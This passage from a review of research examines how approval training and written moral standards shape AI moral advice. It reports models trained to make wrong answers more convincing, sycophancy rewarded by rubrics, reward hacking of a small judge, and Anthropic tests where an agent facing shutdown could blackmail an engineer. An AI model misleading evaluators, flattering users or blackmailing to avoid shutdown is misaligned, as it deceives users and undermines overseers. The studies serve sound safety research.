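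| Advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| "Moral advisor" in favor | 75% | 78% |
| ChatGPT in favor | 70% | 77% |
| "Moral advisor" against | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT against | 27% | 23% |

The recommendation made a difference of 43 to 59 points, while adding an argument made no significant difference. Yet participants thought advice with an argument was more plausible, rating ChatGPT's advice 3.95 with the argument and 3.29 without it on a scale from 0 to 6. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a hard dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it and justify their choice afterwards.

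Moral reasoning can raise people's ratings of advice without changing what they decide. Training on such ratings would teach a model to add arguments, but the experiment doesn't show that the model would favor bad arguments, because each recommendation came with only one. The results also suggest that bad moral advice can do harm even without virtuous language to make it persuasive. People have more settled views about lying to a friend than about a dilemma as extreme as the trolley, so the trolley may exaggerate this effect.

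### Stated and enacted altruism

A model's display of virtue is more worrying if its choices don't live up to it. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk*, compared how altruistically 24 models chose with how altruistic they rated themselves. Each model went through 17 scenarios three times, choosing between a selfish option and an altruistic one, such as keeping $100 or donating all of it. In a separate test, it rated its own altruism on 15 questions, on a scale from 1 to 7.

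The models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Their self-ratings averaged 5.65, which Andric converted to 77.5%, for a "virtue signaling gap" of 11.9 percentage points. Eighteen models rated themselves more than five percentage points above their rate of altruistic choices. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap. It rated itself at 89% but chose the altruistic option 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself at 81%, slightly below its 85% rate of altruistic choices.

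The size of the gap means little, because the two percentages measure different things. A model that rates itself 5 on every question scores 67% after conversion, but it hasn't predicted that it will choose the altruistic option 67% of the time. Harder scenarios would have widened the gap even with the same models. The models were also advising a friend, not choosing whether to make a sacrifice themselves. The altruistic option isn't always the better one, either. In one scenario, a stranger is drowning, and the selfish option of waiting for help instead of swimming out may be wiser advice for a weak swimmer.

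The gap is also not evidence that training for approval had an effect, because Andric tested only released models, with no checkpoints from before preference training, and no human raters judged the self-descriptions. To explain the gap, Andric suggests that developers may reward models for expressing good values but not for acting on them, that models may generally tend to agree with positive self-descriptions, or that what models know may be disconnected from what they choose.

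Imitation could also explain the gap, since people are prone to the same fault. Participants in Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment, for instance, considered themselves more ethical than the others. A model that learned to describe itself from human writing could have picked up this habit before anyone rated its answers.

Andric also suggests that Anthropic's constitutional training might explain its models' smaller average gap of 7.6 points. But Meta's models averaged 7.8 and OpenAI's 8.2, and the differences between developers were not statistically significant.

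### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The closest test of how optimization affects persuasive language is still the non-moral experiment by Wen and colleagues. Besides the reading task described earlier, they trained a model to write programs. They found that evaluators usually checked a program with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes per program to judge whether it was correct.

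As on the reading task, correctness barely improved. The table shows how evaluators' judgments changed on both tasks. Its last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after the extra training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
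| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators made more mistakes because the optimized model's errors were harder to catch, not because the evaluators had stopped trying. They earned more for correct judgments, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the optimized model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. On the reading task, both the imitation-trained model and the optimized one invented evidence, but the optimized model's inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved and evaluators missed its remaining errors far less often. This suggests that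 the faulty reward caused the problem, rather than optimization in general.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the reading task. The reward model scored answers without access to the story they were about. The model being trained received only about the first tenth of an average story. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 89% lacked the information needed to answer. Since the model being trained could seldom work out the right answer, it could earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively. When they reran the original setup, the trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

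Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training on the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72% (guessing would score 50%). When they kept the other changes but again withheld most of the story, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, so they can't show how often the corrected model's wrong answers would have fooled people.

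In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues argued that the missing information was realistic, because people with little time can't check long documents either and many companies shorten texts during training to save computing power. But their original paper had presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning either restriction. The reading results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary preference training. The programming results are better evidence. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

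The criticized setup resembles moral advice more closely than it resembles reading comprehension. Neither the rater who reads the user's account of the birthday dinner nor the chatbot has seen the friend's messages, just as the reward model hadn't seen the story. When nobody can check the facts, a confident and principled tone may earn approval that better judgment can't. In the corrected experiment, accuracy rose substantially once the models had the information they needed, which offers some hope for training on approval. Giving raters both sides of a conflict might improve moral advice in the same way.

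### An experiment on moral display

These studies do not prove that raters choose worse moral advice because it displays virtue, or that training for approval makes such displays more common. Testing the first claim requires advice whose quality varies independently of how much virtue it displays. For each of several hundred conflicts, writers would prepare two pieces of advice, and a panel with both sides' accounts and plenty of time would decide which was better.

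The writers would then make three versions of each piece. The first would be plain. The second would add a few sentences of moral concern, such as "I believe every friendship deserves honesty and respect", without changing the verdict or the reasons. The third would add equally long and polished sentences with no moral content, to control for length and style.

Ordinary raters would compare the versions quickly and without labels. The most informative comparison would be worse advice with moral sentences against better advice without them. Most raters might still choose the better advice, but fewer might do so because of the moral sentences. Comparing the same advice with and without moral sentences would measure the appeal of those sentences more directly. An 80% chance of detecting a preference of 53% over 47% would require about 2,200 independent comparisons.

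The second part would start with a model trained on moral advice that people wrote without a chatbot's help. Researchers would fit a reward model to raters' choices between that model's answers, then optimize the policy at several strengths. They would train a second policy on the choices of raters who saw the same answers with the moral sentences deleted. At each strength, new raters would score their approval of the advice, and the panel would judge it after an editor had removed any moral display. Researchers could also have each checkpoint predict its choices in a set of scenarios, then give it those scenarios to measure stated and enacted altruism on the same scale.

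If the argument about approval is right, stronger optimization should increase both moral display and approval, while the panel's ratings should fall below those of the imitation-trained model. The ratings should fall less for the policy whose raters never saw the moral sentences. If moral display increased but the underlying advice stayed as good as before, the added display could still lead users to trust the model on questions where its judgment is poor.

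## Reinforcement learning against explicit moral standards

Developers can also train a model without human raters by scoring its answers against a written moral standard, as Anthropic did in 2022 with its constitutional principles. Another language model usually does the scoring. The raters' tastes then no longer enter the reward directly, but the standard may contain its own mistakes, and training will optimize for those too.

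### Rubrics for empathy and social harmony

Besides auditing human preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant standards can train a model to agree with people who are wrong. They started with a catalog of 3,602 labels for values observed in real conversations with AI. Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each value was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight, and the researchers kept 200 values that were both risky and common. Claude then predicted, in 20 scenarios, whether a judge devoted to each value would prefer a sycophantic answer or an appropriate one. The researchers took the 50 values for which Claude most often predicted the sycophantic choice and picked 20 that covered a range of themes, including empathy, mentorship and social harmony.

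Claude Opus wrote a grading rubric for each value. The researchers' instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but several of the rubrics reward agreement outright. The social harmony rubric favors responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that suppressed it. The second rubric for social harmony rewards "willingness to disagree and correct".

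The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small assistant from Meta, once on each of the 40 rubrics and once with a neutral judge. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and a larger open model scored them from 1 to 5. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converts each answer's reward *r*<sub>i</sub> into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

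Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean of the eight rewards, divided by their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If seven answers tie and the eighth scores higher, dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth the same advantage whether it leads by one point or three. A judge's mild preference for agreement can therefore affect training as much as a strong one.

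After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested every version on about 3,300 messages and counted inappropriate agreement, meaning responses that failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. The rate averaged 39.88% for versions trained with rubrics that emphasized a value and 36.93% for those trained with rubrics that suppressed it, compared with 37.89% for the neutral judge. About two points of the 2.95-point gap between emphasizing and suppressing therefore came from rewarding the values, and one point from rewarding their opposites. The gap grew steadily with optimization, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The comparisons of released checkpoints described earlier couldn't test for such growth.

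The evidence for any single value is weak. On a related scale of agreeableness, the confidence intervals of 38 of the 40 versions overlapped the neutral model's. But all 20 pairs differed in the expected direction, which would happen by chance about one time in a million.

The researchers had chosen these values to show the effect, so the experiment can't show how often a well-meant standard causes sycophancy. When they repeated it with 20 values drawn at random, emphasizing a value produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it in some cases and less in others. It produced more for self-expression, whose rubric penalizes responses that don't mirror the user's framing, and less for realistic expectations, whose rubric penalizes responses that don't correct unrealistic assumptions. These results fit Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula.

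The judge made no obvious error here, since the behavior it rewarded fits the social harmony rubric. The fault was in the rubric itself, which takes the place of the raters' opinions. Developers can read and rewrite a rubric much more easily than they can find and correct a bias spread across thousands of raters' choices. But nobody measured whether users preferred the more agreeable versions, and the experiment had no imitation baseline, because Llama had already been trained as an assistant when the experiment began. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't test whether optimizing for approval does worse than imitation.

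### Rewarding good moral arguments

A standard can also reward the quality of an argument, whatever values it appeals to. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind, assuming that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic solver to check that a person could fulfill either of two duties but not both. A small Gemma 4 model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, writing eight answers each time. The same model then compared every pair of answers in both orders, and they counted a preference that depended on the order as a tie.

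The model's preferences among arguments were fairly ordinary. On a separate collection of arguments that people had rated, it picked the same winner as people in 78.5% of the pairs it could decide. Where people's preference was strongest, it agreed with them 93.3% of the time. The table shows how the model's behavior changed on tests it hadn't trained on.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
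| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Hedges when giving advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with both narrators of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much more decisive, but its judgment didn't improve. It still sided with both narrators in nearly half of conflicts, now with fewer caveats. For a user who is in the wrong, a firm verdict in their favor may be worse than a hedge. Accuracy on fables fell slightly, but by more than chance would explain. When a larger model rescored the advice, hedging still fell and acceptance of framing still rose, but the drop in hedging was smaller.

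De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tracked 101 features of the model's writing. During training, its answers used many more words such as "must" and "should", and fewer such as "because" and "though". Of the features that changed consistently, words such as "must" and "should" were rewarded most strongly. The studies of raters in the previous section couldn't separate good reasoning from an appealing style. This study used a model as the judge, but it shows that optimizing for good moral arguments can produce a more authoritative style without better verdicts.

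Putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt, with no training, reduced the rate at which the model sided with both narrators to 26.8%. But it also raised the rate at which the model accepted the user's framing to 29.0%, so it didn't fix the model's judgment either.

### Checklists for moral reasoning

A more detailed standard lists what a good answer to a particular dilemma should contain. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) describes one such standard, MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark with 500 public dilemmas, each with 10 to 30 criteria written by people. The criteria cover the considerations and reasoning steps an answer should include, and allow different verdicts.

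*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned this benchmark into a training reward. Each criterion describes a merit or a fault and has a weight. The reward is the weighted share of merits an answer has, minus the weighted share of faults. With equal weights, an answer with eight of ten merits and one of four faults would receive 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55.

The researchers expected that moral questions, which often have several defensible answers, would suit a method that preserves variety. Most reinforcement learning methods look for answers with the highest reward. FlowRL, the alternative they tested, tries to match a whole distribution of answers:

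$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

This resembles the optimum of KL-penalized training given earlier, but it leaves out the starting policy's probabilities, so two answers with equal rewards should become equally common. Suppose a dilemma has just two good answers, with rewards of 0.7 and 0.6. With β = 10, FlowRL would train the model toward giving the first about 73% of the time and the second 27%. A method that only maximized reward would train it toward always giving the first.

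Zhang and colleagues compared FlowRL with four reward-maximizing methods (PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO) on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows average scores for single answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. The theory questions require reasoning within a given ethical framework.

| | Qwen, public dilemmas | Llama, public dilemmas | Qwen, theory | Llama, theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
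| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that matching a distribution has no significant advantage for moral reasoning. That conclusion rests mostly on one strong method, DAPO, which beat the distribution-matching method, FlowRL, in all four comparisons. FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in all four and REINFORCE++ in three.

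Highly rewarded answers to moral dilemmas were also more alike than those to math problems. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for a positive review of a poor dress. The paper includes two answers from each of three trained models, and all six analyze the situation, list the pros and cons of both options, then recommend an honest but constructive review and a private word with the brand. The researchers see this as a sign that good moral answers cluster around a few appropriate approaches. The similarity could equally come from the checklist, because an answer that works through both sides earns points for every consideration it mentions. As with Anthropic's therapy recommendations, the repetition is visible only when answers are compared.

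It is unclear how much of the improvement in scores is real. GPT-5, the benchmark's usual judge, was too expensive to use during training, so Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate its decisions. This small judge agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of criteria for the public dilemmas but only 69% for the theory questions. DAPO's gains were about as large on the theory questions as on the public dilemmas, despite the lower agreement. The paper doesn't make clear whether GPT-5 or the small judge produced the final scores. If it was the small judge, the scores can't show whether the policy learned to reason better or to exploit the judge's mistakes.

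*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, random noise, and the judge's biases, which can include favoring sycophancy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks whether training is exploiting such biases by scoring the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's score falls, the cause can't be a constant difference in strictness. Zhang and colleagues report no such check, though even this check would miss a bias that both judges share.

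Reinforcement learning can also teach a chosen moral theory. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model, rewarding both its decisions and its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the reference answers for 680 ambiguous dilemmas, reasoning as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges by duties and prohibitions) or a virtue ethicist. On new dilemmas, the score for following the chosen theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the model follows the chosen theory relative to the others, so these gains aren't the share of decisions that changed.

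The training clearly carried over to new cases, but that doesn't make the resulting advice better. Judging by the labels, utilitarianism and deontology favor different actions in at least 16% of the test dilemmas. A model can learn either theory well, but where the two theories disagree, at least one of them must be wrong.

### A learned conscience in text games

Fallible moral models have had more encouraging results in games. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated the source code of 25 text adventures, marking harmful acts and rating their severity from 1 to 3. The games' scoring is a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert walkthroughs were immoral.

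The researchers' agent used a language model to propose actions in each situation. It then estimated a value for every proposal, *Q*(*c*, *a*), meaning the future points it could expect after taking action *a* in situation *c*. To give this agent a conscience, the researchers added a classifier that had learned from people's judgments of everyday behavior. The classifier read a short sentence such as "I steal the lamp." and returned an immorality score, *f*(*a*). The agent then chose using adjusted values:

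$$Q'(c,a)=Q(c,a)-\gamma\,\mathbf{1}[f(a)>\tau]$$

The last term is 1 when the immorality score exceeds a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The penalty γ was 10, high enough to rule out nearly any action the classifier labeled immoral.

The conscience reduced the average severity-weighted harm per game from 3.13 to 1.90, a fall of 39%, though the paper's text also gives a figure of 64% that its tables don't support. Progress through the games hardly changed, from 3.68% to 3.64% of the available points. Yet the classifier was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard set of moral questions. A version that used the researchers' own annotations instead of the classifier reduced harm to 0.13, so better moral knowledge would have reduced harm much further.

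Pan and colleagues applied the same idea in 2023 to MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games with annotations for deception, killing, power-seeking and other harms. Their artificial conscience predicted immorality, harm to others' well-being and power-seeking, and subtracted a penalty for each from the value of an action. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, retested it on ten of the games. They also tried leaving a trained agent unchanged and adjusting its choices during play:

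$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

At α = 0 the agent follows its own preferences, and at α = 1 a moral classifier determines its actions. Each classifier targeted a single harm, and the last two rows of the table average the results across classifiers. Harm scores are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

| Agent | Percentage of game points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
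|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Adjusted during play, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Adjusted during play, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

The conscience reduced the agent's violations by about 35% and its points by only 7%, but violations only fell back to roughly the level of random play. Adjusting the agent's choices during play reduced violations a little further, but the agent lost many more points.

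The classifiers could do this much good partly because the agents had no moral training for classifier errors to undo. The agents had learned only to score points, and much of the harm they caused earned no points. They usually behaved no worse than before when a classifier missed a harmful act, and they often had another action available if it wrongly banned a harmless one. A chatbot trained on people's writing starts with much of their moral sense, so a faulty reward can take away good judgment it already has.

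The conscience also worked as a limit rather than a goal. Suppose three actions have immorality scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The agent avoids the first and chooses between the other two by their game value. It gains nothing by lowering the score from 0.2 to 0.1, a difference that may be only noise. Training a model to optimize its moral score would reward such differences. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a version without the threshold, which subtracted a penalty in proportion to the score. That agent caused more harm than the one with the threshold (2.42 compared with 1.90) and made less progress. They concluded that the threshold removed much of the classifier's noise.

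A text-game agent also has few ways to fool its classifier. It picks from a short list of brief commands, whereas a chatbot has an enormous number of possible replies and can keep rewording the same bad advice to make it more appealing. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the agent behaved less immorally with the conscience at every stage of training, with no sign that it eventually learned to get around the conscience. But the agent still had an incentive to take harmful actions that earned points and that the classifier missed, and stronger agents might find more of them.

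Limiting one harm can also push an agent toward another. In the MACHIAVELLI games, Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to fall when deception and spying rose, and vice versa. They suggest this is because the games often offer lying as a milder alternative to violence. The method also doesn't guarantee good morals, since reversing the adjustment made agents with a conscience more harmful again.

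### Ethical advice as training data

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) has since compared training a model directly for a moral test with training it on ethical advice. The tests used fictional situations in which an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something wrong. In one, the agent learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it could blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

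The main comparison was between different sets of Claude-written examples for the model to imitate. In one kind of example, the AI itself faced a temptation similar to those in the tests and resisted it. In the other, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This comparison didn't test imitation against reinforcement learning. The table shows the results. Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text.

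| Examples the model imitated | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Resisting test-like temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons in the answers | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training the AI to copy good behavior alone had a modest effect, even though every example showed it resisting a temptation much like those in the tests. The examples worked far better when the AI also explained its ethical reasons. To get such answers, the researchers told Claude to value both honesty and established rules, then removed this instruction before training.

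The advice examples worked as well as the largest test-like set, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also did better on a broader automated audit of misbehavior. A model trained for a moral test can do well on it and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like situations, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

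In a small test of approval as a filter, the researchers filtered the test-like examples by their scores from Anthropic's reward model. This worked even worse than keeping every example in which the AI had resisted the temptation. They think the reward model was poor at identifying good behavior in these situations, so the result reflects reward-model error more than what people would have approved.

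The advice examples worked mostly because Claude revised them. It drafted each answer, then rewrote it after rereading the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The quality of the examples therefore limits what imitation can achieve, and a developer can improve them before training. But a plain imitation baseline would copy people's first answers, whereas these examples came from a model that had already been through preference training.

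Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs before training it to hold conversations. With a large enough set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. To test whether such gains last, they took four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on the documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The three versions kept their advantage and the fourth also improved, so reinforcement learning did not undo the earlier moral training.

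In a separate comparison, the researchers varied only the reinforcement learning. They added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools that the model never needed to conversations with harmful requests. Misbehavior on the tests fell faster than with the plain conversations. The researchers say they have also used their test-like and advice prompts in reinforcement learning, with similar effects. They give no figures, so their results can't show whether rewarding good advice works better or worse than imitating it.
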